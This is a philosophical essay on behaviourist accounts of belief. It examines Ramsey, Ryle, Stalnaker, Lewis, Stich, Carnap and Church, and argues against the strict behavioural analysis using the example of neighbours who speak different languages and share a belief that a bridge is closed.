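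Ramsey then considered a thinker whose language he did not know. To say that this person believes the bridge is not open is to say that some combination of words and feeling in his mind has the right causal properties. Ramsey thought he could specify these properties for simple beliefs, but for more complicated ones only by reference to a particular language, and he suspected that the apparent ways round this were illusory. He said he was certain that the meaning of a sentence depends on the actions that asserting it would lead to, or more vaguely on its possible causes and effects, but he was certain of nothing more definite.

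In *The Nature of Believing* (1932–33), R. B. Braithwaite, another Cambridge philosopher, proposed that for a human to believe a proposition is to entertain it and be disposed to act as if it were true. Entertaining a proposition means having it in mind, which the novelist and the lawyer also do, so only the disposition distinguishes the believer from them. This answers Hume's question, but taken literally the formula fits only occurrent belief, since a sleeping person entertains no propositions. To cover standing belief, it would have to drop the entertaining condition or make that a disposition too.

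Gilbert Ryle's example in *The Concept of Mind* is a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater tells himself and others so, agrees when they say it, objects when they deny it, and draws conclusions from it. He also skates warily, shudders, imagines accidents and warns other skaters. Ryle says that all of these hang on "a common propositional hook", meaning that the thinness of the ice connects them. But this restates the problem of what unites the many manifestations of one belief.

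### Movements, actions and reduction

Timothy Sprigge states the behavioural analysis strictly enough to test. He observes that philosophers usually agree that "believe" is a dispositional word but disagree about what a believer is disposed to do. The behaviourist thinks that ascribing a belief to a man is a claim about physical events, such as movements of his body, that would occur, or would be likely to occur, in more or less specifiable situations. An extreme mentalist thinks that the claim concerns private mental events, and a moderate mentalist thinks that it concerns both.

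By this standard, none of the five authors is straightforwardly a behaviourist about human belief. Bain counts relief in advance as a mark of belief, Peirce counts what people imagine, and Braithwaite requires the believer to entertain the proposition. Ryle's skater shudders and pictures disasters, which makes Ryle a moderate mentalist. Ramsey comes closest with his chicken example, but he set it aside before discussing beliefs expressed in words.

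Ryle's position is disputed. Smith and Jones (1986), in *The Philosophy of Mind*, present him as a behaviourist who holds that having a belief is just a matter of certain "iffy" propositions being true of one's behaviour, such as that one would warn others if they came near. Owens replies that Ryle's dispositions include dispositions to think and feel. Owens adds that the behaviourist label, which Ryle foresaw and called harmless, has led people to treat the failure of behaviourism as the failure of Ryle's own view. Ryle's example of the skater supports Owens. But Smith and Jones describe a position that people have certainly attributed to Ryle, and their objections to it matter whether or not he held it.

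These authors also mostly write about actions. Bain's stag acts to achieve an end, Peirce's believer acts to get desired results, and Ryle's skater warns people. The chicken is an exception, because abstaining from caterpillars isn't a movement. The chicken might be scratching, sleeping or running about, and each of these counts as abstaining because it could have eaten a caterpillar and didn't. So even the simplest case in this literature is hard to describe in terms of which muscles move.

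Few of them promised a full reduction, which would replace talk of belief with talk of behaviour that mentions nothing mental. Bain wanted to place belief under the will, which is still part of the mind. Ryle wanted to do without hidden episodes behind intelligent behaviour, but he was content to describe that behaviour with words such as "warn" and "object". Ramsey said only that the pragmatist view "might well be held" about the chicken. Rudolf Carnap was more ambitious and explained belief in terms of people's responses to sentences. The strict analysis is best seen as a version of these views that removes everything mental from both the manifestations of belief and the conditions that trigger them.

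### The man who wants to get wet

Suppose somebody tries this with the belief that it will rain:

*S* believes that it will rain if and only if *S* would take an umbrella on going out.

In 1957 Roderick Chisholm, in *Perceiving*, and Peter Geach, in *Mental Acts*, attacked analyses of this kind. What a believer does depends on what he wants, and the definition leaves out what *S* wants. Geach's example is Samuel Johnson, who did penance in the market-place at Uttoxeter by standing bareheaded in the rain. If Johnson stood waiting for a shower, he was acting on a belief that it would rain, but nobody could have recognised this without knowing that he wished to do penance. Someone with the same wish would leave his umbrella at home because he believed that it would rain.

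The obvious repair is to mention the desire:

*S* believes that it will rain if and only if *S* would take an umbrella on going out, if *S* wanted to stay dry.

This handles Johnson correctly, since he would have taken an umbrella if he had wanted to stay dry. It also needs clauses about other beliefs, for instance that umbrellas keep rain off and that this one isn't broken. Smith and Jones regard this as one of the main difficulties for a Rylean analysis, because anyone who tries to speak only of behaviour always has to mention more beliefs. The desire is no easier to remove. An analysis of wanting to stay dry in terms of behaviour would presumably say that *S* would take an umbrella if *S* believed that it would rain, so each definition would depend on the other.

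Braithwaite had recognised in *Belief and Action* (1946) that what a believer does also depends on "springs of action", such as the believer's intentions, desires and needs when an occasion for action arises. He took these to be internal states that help cause behaviour. This avoids the circle as long as one does not also try to define the springs in terms of behaviour. Belief is then reduced to behaviour and desire, which is a substantial claim but falls short of the reduction to behaviour alone that a strict behaviourist wants.

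A person's behaviour shows what she wants only to someone who knows roughly what she believes, so wanting is hard to explain separately from belief. One might try to explain it the way engineers explain the goal of a homing torpedo, which has a ship as its target if it keeps correcting its course until it hits the ship. But a person who wants to stay dry corrects course only when she believes she is about to get wet. If she doesn't notice the clouds, she will walk into the rain while still wanting to stay dry.

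### Defining belief and desire together

A circle of this kind need not be fatal. The equation *x* + *y* = 10 does not settle what *x* is, and neither does *x* − *y* = 4, but together they settle that *x* is 7 and *y* is 3. Perhaps behaviour fixes belief and desire jointly though it can't fix either alone. Robert Stalnaker, in *Inquiry* (1984), gives a pair of definitions of this form:

- Someone desires that *p* if and only if they have a disposition to do things that would generally make *p* true, provided that their beliefs were correct.
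- Someone believes that *p* if and only if they have a disposition to do things that would generally get them what they want, provided that *p* and the rest of their beliefs were correct.

The analysis can accommodate Johnson, who wants to do penance in the rain. Standing bareheaded satisfies that desire only if it rains, so it shows his belief that it will rain just as well as carrying an umbrella shows someone else's.

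Ramsey had already shown, in *Truth and Probability* (1926), how one might work out both beliefs and desires from a person's choices. He assumed that people choose whatever they expect to satisfy their desires best, given how likely they think each result is. Then he looked for a proposition whose truth the person doesn't care about for its own sake. Suppose she prefers a dinner to a drink, but doesn't mind whether she gets the dinner if the proposition is true and the drink if it is false, or the reverse. She must then think the proposition as likely to be true as false. Offering her gambles on it, as on a fair coin, shows which outcomes she values halfway between two others. Repeating this builds a scale for her desires.

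With the scale in place, one can measure how strongly she believes that it will rain. Suppose she is indifferent between getting *A* for certain and a gamble that gives her *B* if it rains and *C* if it doesn't. If *v* stands for the value she places on an outcome, and *B* and *C* are worth the same to her in either weather, then

her degree of belief in rain = (*v*(*A*) − *v*(*C*)) / (*v*(*B*) − *v*(*C*)).

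If *A* is a drink worth 6 to her, *B* is a dinner worth 10 and *C* is nothing, her degree of belief is 0.6. We can work this out without knowing her desires beforehand.

This improves on the umbrella definition, and it shows that the charge of circularity alone does not refute the behaviourist. But the method relies on her choosing consistently and understanding the gambles. If she mishears "rain" as "train", the same choices measure a different belief. So whoever offers the gambles has to know how she understands them, which is itself a matter of what she believes.

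A second problem is that the same behaviour can fit more than one combination of belief and desire. Suppose two people leave their umbrellas at home. One believes that it will rain and wants to get wet, and the other believes that it will stay fine and wants to keep dry. We can usually tell them apart by their further behaviour. If each can choose between ten pounds if it rains and ten pounds if it doesn't, they will choose differently, provided that both want the money. But we could always save the wrong interpretation by supposing that someone wants to lose money too, and by adding another odd desire for each new test. To rule this out, we have to assume that people mostly want things it makes sense for them to want, which is a sensible assumption but not a fact about how their bodies move.

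Stalnaker's definition also works badly for mathematics. A truth of arithmetic holds however things turn out, so acting in a way that would succeed if it were true is just acting in a way that would succeed. Every such truth therefore corresponds to the same disposition. Ramsey had accepted something similar in 1927. He held that the propositions of pure mathematics exclude no possibility, and that a sentence which excludes no possibility expresses no attitude of belief. But Bain's best example of a belief that no tyrant could change was a piece of multiplication, which on Ramsey's view would not express a belief at all.

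Another way to define the two together goes through inner states. David Lewis, around 1970, adapted a method from Ramsey's work on scientific theories. Write down everything that common sense says about how belief (*b*) and desire (*d*) arise from perception, affect each other and lead to behaviour, as one long sentence *T*(*b*, *d*). Then replace the two names with variables:

There are an *x* and a *y* such that *T*(*x*, *y*).

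The new sentence uses no word for belief or desire, and we can define belief as whatever plays the part of *x*. Smith and Jones defend a view of this type. They hold that beliefs are states, presumably of the brain, that we identify by how they combine with other states to produce behaviour. They treat desires the same way, and argue that this avoids the circularity that defeats Ryle's dispositional analysis.

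This definition avoids the circle by giving up the claim that belief is only a disposition to behave. The new sentence is about states that cause behaviour, so to count as a believer, Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, would need to have such states inside him as well as behave like a believer. On either kind of joint definition, no belief has its own set of behavioural dispositions. What the signer would do because she believes that the bridge is closed depends on everything else she believes and wants, so someone who shares that belief might share hardly any of her dispositions.

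Both joint definitions also leave open how to describe behaviour. If the behaviour consists of actions, such as taking an umbrella or warning a cyclist, the definitions still contain terms that apply only to creatures with intentions. If it consists of movements, someone has to specify which ones, and a Portuguese speaker and a signer use different movements to express the same belief about the bridge.

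## The objection that the same belief produces different movements

The philosopher Rowland Stout, who still thinks behaviourism may be true, takes its central claim to be that a state of mind is a disposition to behave in a particular way. If "a particular way" means a type of movement, then people who share a belief should be disposed to move alike, but the three people in the river town are not. When a friend asks how to get across, one makes Portuguese sounds, another makes Mandarin sounds, and the signer may make no sound.

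Nobody has a finished analysis to test this against. Putnam (1968), in *Brains and Behavior*, remarked that the reduction of mind to behaviour "was never carried out in even one possible way". A strict analysis of a single belief would presumably look like this:

*S* believes that the bridge is closed if and only if *S* is disposed to make movements of type *M* in circumstances of type *C*.

Both *M* and *C* need physical descriptions. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Behaviorism*, a lecture handout by the philosopher Alex Byrne, counts any physical change to a creature's body, perhaps in relation to its surroundings, as physical behaviour. The emission of sounds from someone's mouth is one example.

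### The argument

1. If the strict analysis is correct, there is a type of disposition, described by physical triggers and physical movements, that everyone who believes that the bridge is closed has and nobody else has.
2. The Portuguese speaker, the Mandarin speaker and the signer all believe that the bridge is closed.
3. Any disposition of this type that the three share is one that some people without the belief have too.
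4. So the strict analysis is not correct.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and few people would deny that the three share a belief, so the argument depends mostly on premise 3. This premise rules out only a shared disposition to move that distinguishes the three from people who lack the belief. They share many other dispositions to move, such as blinking when grit blows off the road, but people who think that the bridge is open share those too.

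Their answers to the friend don't supply one. To say *a ponte está fechada*, the Portuguese speaker has to close her lips for the *p*. The Mandarin speaker can say *qiáo fēng le* without closing his lips, but his pitch has to rise on the first syllable and stay high on the second. The signer's answer depends on the shape, position and motion of her hands and on her facial movements.

The triggers differ as well. A question in Portuguese prompts the Portuguese speaker to answer, but she has no disposition to answer when the same question is asked in Mandarin, though she might frown or shrug. A question in sign language has to be seen, so it can't prompt anyone in the dark. Even if a physiologist found some twitch common to all three answers, the analysis would still lack a common trigger.

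One speaker can also express the same belief through different movements. The Portuguese speaker could write the news on cardboard instead of saying it. A behaviourist could reply that her belief is a set of dispositions to speak and to write, and that her Portuguese neighbours have the same set. But speakers of different languages may share none of the verbal dispositions.

The argument resembles Chisholm's objection, which also starts from believers who behave differently. In Chisholm's cases, they do so because they differ in what they want or what else they believe. Here all three want to help the friend and agree about the river. A critic could say, with some justification, that knowing Portuguese is partly a matter of having beliefs about Portuguese words, so this is only Chisholm's objection with an unusual set of background beliefs. But the usual response to Chisholm, which defines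 belief and desire together by their joint effects on behaviour, assumes some description of that behaviour, and the case of the three speakers calls that description into question.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two standard objections to traditional dispositional accounts, Chisholm's and the objection that some beliefs have only a loose connection with behaviour. It does not list the objection that the same belief produces different movements, but Bertrand Russell came close to making it. In *My Philosophical Development*, he writes that a person who sees a dog may use the word "dog", while a cat arches its back and hisses, and its hair stands on end. Russell thought that the hissing expressed a belief just as much as the word did, and he took the belief itself to be a state of the organism. The movements are very different, although the cat and the person may not believe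 quite the same thing.

It is easy to confuse two claims here:

- For every believer, there is some disposition to move that goes with the belief.
- There is some disposition to move that goes with the belief in every believer.

Every house on a street may have a key that opens its front door, even if no single key opens them all. Similarly, the strict analysis requires one way of showing a belief that everyone who holds it shares, but ordinary experience supports, at most, the claim that each of them has some way of showing it.

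### One movement, different beliefs

Suppose people on the far bank use another sign language, in which the signer's movements for "the bridge is closed" mean "the bridge is painted". A woman there makes those movements and then walks across. She and the signer have made the same movements to express different beliefs. So making a particular type of movement isn't enough for having a particular belief, and the three neighbours show that it isn't necessary either.

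In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, Stephen Stich gives an example in which Americans use "chicory" for a bitter plant with curly leaves and "endive" for a smooth one with tightly packed leaves, while the English use the words the other way round. (Friends assured him that the facts are messier, but he asks readers to ignore this.) John is American and Robin is English. Neither has knowingly seen or tasted either plant, but each has heard that "chicory" can be bitter. When a hostess offers each of them a chicory salad, both say "No thanks, chicory is bitter."

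Most of the people Stich asked felt somewhat inclined to say that John and Robin have the same belief, but more inclined to say that they don't. Americans hesitated to say that Robin believes that chicory is bitter. One student suggested that Robin believes "that the stuff he calls 'chicory' is bitter". Yet nearly everyone agreed that they would use the Chinese word for endive if they had to report his belief in Chinese.

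Two people can even make the same sounds in the same language and contradict each other. Stich imagines two presidential candidates who each sincerely say, "I will be the next president of the United States." Their beliefs can't both be true, but a behaviourist who sorted beliefs by sound would have to count the candidates as agreeing.

Stich used these cases against a different theory, which counts inner states as the same belief if they have the same causal connections with perception, behaviour and other inner states. The cases are at least as much of a problem for an analysis that mentions only movements.

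### All three avoid the bridge

A behaviourist may reply that we should look for the common behaviour in people's actions rather than their speech. On a weekday morning, all three people who share the belief take the long way round. One cycles, one walks and one drives, and they set out from different streets, but none of them crosses the bridge. That is a fair physical description of what they have in common, since behaviour can include a body's relation to its surroundings. Descriptions of this kind also apply to creatures that have no language.

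The reply works quite well for beliefs like this one, but not perfectly. Someone who believes that the bridge is open but is afraid of heights will also avoid it, and someone who has learned that it is closed may still set out to cross it. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) discuss Ben, who receives an email about the closure, complains about it to his wife and perhaps starts to work out a new route, but sets off by his usual route in the morning. Schwitzgebel treats Ben as an indeterminate case because Ben fits only part of the usual pattern for the belief. A behaviourist who judged Ben's belief only by the route he takes would have to ignore what he said to his wife.

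The larger problem is that many beliefs, such as the belief that there is no largest prime number, have nothing to do with where people go. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Multiplying all the primes on any finite list and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them. For example, 2, 3 and 5 give 31. The new number must have a prime factor that isn't on the list, so no finite list contains every prime, and there is no largest one.

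Three mathematicians who speak different languages can all believe that there is no largest prime, but this belief doesn't lead them to share a nonverbal action, such as avoiding a certain road. None of them is looking for the largest prime, but that doesn't distinguish them from a florist who has never thought about primes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an American homebody's belief that there is at least one church in Nice as an example of a belief with little practical relevance. Even she might look for a church if she were in Nice, whatever language she spoke. To show what they believe about primes, the mathematicians have to do something like correct a student or turn down a bet, which requires words or signs.

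Mathematical notation is international, so they might all write the same formula on a blackboard, but that notation is also a learned code, and Euclid proved the theorem without it. The behaviourist could also restrict the analysis to practical beliefs, much as Ramsey did in his chicken example. Beliefs about primes would then need another account, and it would be odd if "believes" meant something quite different for numbers than for bridges.

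### A list of movements

The analysis could mention many types of movement instead of one:

*S* believes that the bridge is closed if and only if *S* is disposed to make *M*₁ or *M*₂ or *M*₃ or ...

The Portuguese sounds might be *M*₁, the Mandarin sounds *M*₂ and the signs *M*₃, each with its own trigger. The three neighbours now share a disposition to do something on the list.

Such lists are acceptable in principle. Many arrangements of chess pieces are checkmate, and they may have no shape in common. But in all of them, and in no others, a player's king is under attack and that player has no legal move. This rule doesn't mention checkmate, so someone who had never heard of checkmate could apply it to a new arrangement.

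The behaviourist needs a rule for which movements belong on the list for the belief that the bridge is closed, because the list has no end. Two brothers might agree tonight that a red towel on the balcony will mean that the bridge is closed. From then on, hanging out the towel belongs on the list, though no fact about the towel or the arm that hangs it explains why. The obvious rule, that the movement must mean that the bridge is closed, uses the notion of content that the analysis was supposed to explain.

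The philosopher Blanshard (1967) made a similar complaint in *The Problem of Consciousness*, a debate with the psychologist B. F. Skinner. He argued that a behaviourist who uses "rage" to name a kind of behaviour would not apply the word to the limp, drooping behaviour of sorrow. The behaviourist applies it to behaviour that normally expresses rage, so he has to know the word's old meaning to give it the new one. Blanshard was thinking of conscious emotions, but anyone who lists the movements for a belief must likewise already know what the belief is in order to choose them.

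The behaviourist can fairly answer that how people compile a list is a separate question from what makes the list correct. Chemists, for example, relied on the ordinary word "water" to choose their samples before they discovered that water is H₂O. But they found something in the samples that they could then test for without relying on the word. Nobody has found anything like that in the Portuguese sounds, the signs and the towel.

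The list also counts some people as having the belief when they lack it. Stich describes Mrs T, who gradually lost her memory in old age. Shortly before her death, when someone asked what had happened to President McKinley, she would still say that he was assassinated. But she could not say what an assassination was, whether McKinley was alive or dead, or what dying was. Nearly everyone Stich asked said that she no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. A behaviourist could exclude people like her by requiring several items from the list instead of one, which seems sensible but still doesn't supply the rule.

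Hocutt, in *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms*, thinks that critics attack a claim few behaviourists ever made, namely that everybody in a given state of mind behaves in the same obvious way. Most have claimed only that each state of mind affects a person's dispositions in some way that others could discover. A spartan in pain need not moan, as long as the pain makes some difference to what he is disposed to do. The different-movements objection doesn't refute this modest claim, since each of the three neighbours would behave differently if they thought the bridge was open. But Hocutt's claim is about differences within one person, so it gives no reason to count the Portuguese speaker's difference and the signer's as the same belief.

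### A disposition relative to a language

Perhaps the definition should mention languages explicitly:

*S* believes that the bridge is closed if and only if *S* speaks some language *L* and is disposed to produce *f*(*L*) in response to *g*(*L*).

Here, for each language, *g* gives the movements that ask about the bridge, and *f* gives the movements that answer. For Portuguese, *f* gives the sound of *a ponte está fechada*. This accounts for the different triggers. It also accounts for the woman on the far bank, because her movements are right for the signer's language but not for her own.

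Wealth is relative in a similar way. One person may be rich in euros and another in yuan, though they own no banknotes of the same kind. We can compare them using an exchange rate, which we can find by watching what traders swap, without already knowing who is rich. The behaviourist needs a similar method for *f*, one that finds the right sounds in each language without first asking which sentence means that the bridge is closed. Carnap, Church and Quine all worked on how to match sentences across languages, and the different-movements objection does not by itself prove that this can't be done in behavioural terms.

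Even with such a method, the definition would leave out babies and dogs, who speak no language. It would also have trouble explaining bilingual people. Suppose a woman who speaks Portuguese and Mandarin hears in Portuguese that the bridge is closed, and a minute later tells a tourist in Mandarin. One conversation has given her dispositions to say so in both languages. The natural explanation is that she learned one thing and can say it in two ways. But if believing it is just having at least one of these dispositions, her belief doesn't explain why she has both.

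### Asserting that the bridge is closed

The three neighbours make different movements but perform the same action, since each tells the friend that the bridge is closed. Byrne notes that Ryle meant actions by "behaviour", and for that reason leaves Ryle out of his classification of behaviourists. The analysis would then be that someone who believes that the bridge is closed is disposed to assert this when a question about the bridge comes up and nothing interferes.

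This restores the common element, but it explains believing that the bridge is closed in terms of asserting that it is closed. The assertion has the same content as the belief, so a person who wondered how a belief can have a content will wonder the same about an assertion. Asserting also seems to require a mind. An actor who has learned the sounds *qiáo fēng le* by heart can produce them perfectly without telling anybody anything. He seems to lack an understanding of the words and an intention to inform someone.

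Colin McGinn generalises from examples of this sort. He observes that many types of movement can count as behaving thoughtfully. He thinks the concept of behaviour already includes psychological factors, so behaviourism can't reduce the mind to matter. This is no objection to those who never wanted such a reduction, as Ryle probably didn't. It is still worth knowing that people who believe something tend to assert it, but this connects two notions that both involve content and explains neither in simpler terms.

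A behaviourist who tries to pick out the action by its physical effects faces two problems. All three neighbours get their friends to turn back, and the behaviourist can describe the path of a friend's body without mentioning content. But a rumour of a fierce dog on the bridge would also turn the friends back, and an assertion about prime numbers has no such effect.

Describing behaviour as actions rather than movements also doesn't give each belief its own kind of behaviour. Byrne points out that a belief can lead to practically any sort of action or movement, depending on the person's other attitudes. If a man believes that a bridge is closed and wants a rival to waste an hour, he will tell the rival that it is open.

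Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, argues that behaviourists can avoid circular definitions as functionalists do, by using the kind of sentence Lewis adapted from Ramsey, if they can refer to whatever underlies people's dispositions and causes their behaviour. These sentences still have to describe behaviour. If they describe it as asserting that the bridge is closed, the definition still includes content. If they describe it as making certain Portuguese sounds, the definition fits the Portuguese speaker but not the Mandarin speaker.

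One could replace "asserts" with a variable too, so that belief, desire and assertion are whatever things stand in the right pattern of relations to one another, to perception and to what people then do. This might work. The three neighbours would then share a very abstract pattern that their different movements all fit, but the behaviourist would no longer be looking for a type of movement.

### Whether they share exactly one belief

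The behaviourist can also reject premise 2 and say that the neighbours have three different beliefs, which we group together for convenience. This is less absurd than it sounds, because Stich found that people often don't have a settled view about whether two beliefs are the same. He imagines future scientists whose theory of hydrogen is very different from ours, but who also say that the *Hindenburg* exploded because it was filled with hydrogen. When asked whether these scientists believe what we believe, people who haven't studied philosophy tend to answer "yes and no".

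But people also attribute the same belief to individuals who differ greatly. Suppose someone tells two people, one blind and one sighted, that there is a cat in the next room, and both take his word for it. It is natural to say that they believe the same thing. Stich thinks this holds even for Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, though very different experiences would have led her to the belief. People become less sure that the listeners share a belief if the report is about an auburn cat with light blue eyes and a dark brown tail.

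They also allow for differences in what believers infer. In a well-known experiment, psychologists show people four half-covered cards and ask which covers they must remove to find out whether a simple rule about the cards is true. Some choose the right two cards, more choose a wrong pair, and others choose only one. It seems unlikely that these groups all have different beliefs about what the task is.

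If sharing a belief is a matter of similarity, the similarity can't be in the neighbours' movements. *A ponte está fechada*, "the bridge is closed", sounds far more like *a ponte está aberta*, "the bridge is open", than like anything in Mandarin. If agreement depended on similar movements, the Portuguese speaker would be closer to a Portuguese neighbour who contradicts her than to the Mandarin speaker who agrees with her. A behaviourist could also count the neighbours' detours around the bridge, but the belief about primes has no comparable behaviour to count.

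It would also be hard to maintain that people with different languages never quite believe the same thing. Courts hear witnesses through interpreters and treat them as confirming or contradicting one another. A Mandarin speaker can learn from a Portuguese speaker's translated warning that the bridge is closed. Like Averroes's argument from teaching, these practices suggest that two people can share something, though they don't show what it is.

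Stich himself thinks judgements about belief vary with the setting in which someone asks. His example is Peter, who is colour-blind without knowing it. If Peter keeps putting green Christmas decorations in the box for red ones, it sounds odd to explain this simply by saying he believes they are red. But if he works at a chemical factory, is told to pull the red lever in an emergency, and pulls a green one, it is natural to say he believed it was red. Perhaps "the same belief" also means slightly different things in different settings, but it is hard to think of an ordinary setting in which people would deny that the three neighbours agree about the bridge.

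### What follows if the argument succeeds

If the argument is sound, believing that the bridge is closed is not a disposition to make any one type of movement. Lists and references to languages don't save the strict analysis unless someone finds a rule for extending them that doesn't rely on meaning.

The different-movements objection is narrower than some others. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy), thinks the most telling objection concerns causes. If Brad's jealousy just is his tendency to behave jealously, it can't cause that pattern of behaviour, because nothing causes itself. This objection is equally strong whether we describe Brad's behaviour as movements or as actions. The different-movements objection has little force against an account in terms of actions, unless the account's defender also promises to explain content.

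The argument also doesn't show that two people could have all the same dispositions but different beliefs, since the neighbours' dispositions differ. Byrne calls the claim that no such pair is possible "supervenient behaviourism", and points out that it follows from the strict analysis but does not imply it. Similarly, checkmate in chess does not consist in any one arrangement of pieces, but if two boards have the same arrangement and the same player to move, then, leaving aside a rare pawn capture, either both are checkmate or neither is.

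Refuting supervenient behaviourism would require two individuals with all the same dispositions but different mental states. Putnam tried to describe a similar case for pain. He imagined "X-worlders", who feel pain but do not even admit to having pains, and concluded that the statement that someone is in pain entails no statement about behaviour. Schwitzgebel, in *Why I Evince No Worry about Super-Spartans* (2017), doubts that this should have worried any behaviourist. Byrne adds that even if such a story works for pain, a parallel one about belief would be less convincing. Byrne does not state the reason, but it is probably that pain has a distinctive feeling, which we can imagine behind a calm face, whereas the belief that the bridge is closed has no such feeling.

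John and Robin may be a better example. Neither could tell the two plants apart, so their bodily dispositions might match completely, yet many people think that one has a belief about chicory and the other about endive. If they are right, what John and Robin believe depends partly on the communities around them. But this conclusion depends on a judgement that Stich's informants found difficult, not on the fact that other people express one belief with different movements.

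The argument also does not show that beliefs are immaterial. A sundial, a pendulum clock and a quartz watch can all show noon, though a shadow moves across one, a weight swings in another and a crystal vibrates in the third. Nobody concludes from this that something immaterial tells the time. The three neighbours could each have a physical state that carries the same content, even if these states lead to different movements. Putnam observed that logical behaviourists and dualists agree on one point, which is that events in the brain have nothing to do with the meaning of a remark such as "he is in pain". Giving up behaviourism therefore does not commit anyone to dualism, and it allows materialists to appeal again to what happens in the brain.

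## Whether translation between languages can save the analysis

A Portuguese sentence, a Mandarin sentence and a sequence of signs can all express the belief that the bridge is closed, and their obvious common feature is that each translates the others. If a behaviourist could explain translation by what people are disposed to do, the three neighbours who use them would share a disposition after all, which is to agree to some sentence that translates "the bridge is closed".

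According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traditional dispositional accounts often cite this kind of agreement, or assent. Assent fits the case of the three neighbours because they don't have to volunteer anything. When a friend puts the sentence to them as a question, one says *sim*, one says *duì* and one nods.

### Carnap's definition

The logician Rudolf Carnap came to belief through the problem of when one sentence can replace another. If "The bridge is closed and the ferry is running" is true, it stays true when you replace either half with another true sentence. But Carnap observed in *Meaning and Necessity* (1947) that "John believes that it is raining now" can become false when you replace "it is raining now" with another true sentence. Even a logically equivalent sentence can make the report false, since John may not have noticed the equivalence.

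A simple definition would be that John believes it is raining if and only if he is disposed to respond affirmatively to "it is raining". But the Portuguese speaker (call her Rosa) knows no English, so a definition like this would deny her the belief about the bridge. Carnap's definition allows for other languages. Applied to the bridge, it comes to this:

*S* believes that the bridge is closed if and only if there is a sentence *T* in some language *L* such that *T* in *L* has the same structure of meaning as "the bridge is closed" in English, and *S* is disposed to respond affirmatively to *T* as a sentence of *L*.

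For Rosa, *T* is *a ponte está fechada*, and for the signer it is a sequence of signs. They satisfy the same definition with different sentences, just as two people can both be rich while holding different currencies.

Carnap called the required match intensional isomorphism. Two sentences match in this way if they are built in the same way from corresponding parts, and each pair of parts is "L-equivalent", meaning that the rules of the languages alone guarantee that both apply to the same things. "2 + 5" matches "II sum V", but neither matches "7", which names the same number but is not built from two other numerals. This is why someone can believe that there are seven boats without having thought of them as two and five.

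The condition suits formal languages better than it suits the languages spoken in the river town. *Qiáo fēng le* has a word for the bridge, a word for sealing off and a particle that marks a change, but no article and nothing that corresponds to "is". If the sentences have to match part for part, the Mandarin speaker doesn't share Rosa's belief.

In other cases the condition is too lax. Church (1954), in *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief*, introduces two simple predicates for positive whole numbers. *P* applies to the numbers below 3. *Q* applies to a number *n* if there are positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* such that *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ*. The number 1 qualifies, since 1 + 1 = 2, and so does 2, since 3² + 4² = 5². According to Fermat's Last Theorem, which Church had to assume and Andrew Wiles later proved, no higher number does. *P* and *Q* are therefore L-equivalent, so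 under this condition "some number is *Q* but not *P*" matches "some number is *P* but not *P*". A mathematician in 1954 who thought Fermat was wrong could have believed the first sentence without believing the second, which is a contradiction. Church concluded that the corresponding parts must be synonymous, not merely L-equivalent.

That correction is sensible, but it makes the definition depend entirely on sameness of meaning, which a behaviourist still has to explain in terms of behaviour.

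The phrase "as a sentence of *L*" also needs explaining. Suppose a newcomer to the town has mixed up *fechada* and *aberta*, and thinks the bridge is open. If someone asks him whether *a ponte está fechada*, he says *sim*. To avoid crediting him with the belief that it is closed, Carnap would have to say that he is answering in his own private version of Portuguese. But we can tell which version he is using only by finding out what he takes the words to mean, and that is one of his beliefs. Liars cause a similar problem, and adding "if *S* were honest" doesn't help much, because an honest person is roughly someone who assents only to what she believes.

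### Church's German reader

Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton, raised a different difficulty in *On Carnap's Analysis of Statements of Assertion and Belief* (1950). His own example was a report of something Seneca said, but he meant the argument to apply to belief as well. Compare an ordinary report with a version of Carnap's analysis:

(1) Rosa believes that the bridge is closed.

(2) Rosa is disposed to respond affirmatively to some sentence, in some language, that means what "the bridge is closed" means in English.

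If we translate both sentences into German for a reader who knows no English, the first becomes *Rosa glaubt, dass die Brücke gesperrt ist*, and he learns what Rosa believes. The second becomes a German sentence that still contains four English words, because (2) is about those particular words and translating them would change what it is about. From this the reader learns only that Rosa would accept something with the same meaning as the four English words, and he can't tell what that meaning is.

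A correct translation preserves meaning. If (1) and (2) meant the same in English, their German translations would also mean the same. But the translations give the reader different information, so (1) and (2) differ in meaning.

English readers easily miss this because they understand the quoted words and can hardly help using that knowledge. Inferring (1) from (2) requires the further fact that "the bridge is closed" means in English that the bridge is closed. Church took this to be an ordinary fact about English that could have been otherwise, and (2) does not include it. He didn't think the argument depended on the existence of German. He later explained that a second language is a useful device for separating what is essential to a statement's meaning from what is accidental to its wording.

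Some philosophers reply that translators often translate quoted words. In a German edition of an English novel, for example, the characters speak German inside the quotation marks. But a novel's translator does this so that readers can follow the story, and nobody would translate the quoted words in "'Grass is green' is an English sentence". Carnap's analysis also specifies that the sentence is English, so the quoted words must stay in English.

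Carnap could also reply that "English" in his analysis means a system defined by its rules, one of which settles what "the bridge is closed" means, rather than the language people speak in Britain and America. Church anticipated this reply and agreed that it would remove his objection. But anyone who understood "English" in this sense would already know what every English sentence means, and the reader in Dresden doesn't. The reply is also odd coming from Carnap, because he introduced his analysis with examples from ordinary English.

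Perhaps this should not worry a behaviourist very much. A behaviourist may claim only to have discovered what belief consists in, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and not to have found a synonym for "believes". Carnap similarly required an analysis to be logically equivalent to the original, but did not require it to be synonymous. Still, Church's argument shows that (2) identifies the belief by using an English sentence as a label for its content, which works only for people who know what the sentence means.

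### Belief as a theoretical term

In *On Belief-Sentences*, his reply to Church of 1954, Carnap no longer defined belief by responses to sentences. He proposed instead to write

Rosa has the relation *B* to "the bridge is closed" as a sentence of English.

The rules for *B* would not imply that Rosa knows English or any other language, and one could replace the English sentence with a synonymous one from any other language. Her behaviour could confirm to some degree that she has the relation, but no description of her behaviour would entail it. Carnap called *B* a "theoretical construct", comparable to the terms physicists use for things they can't observe directly.

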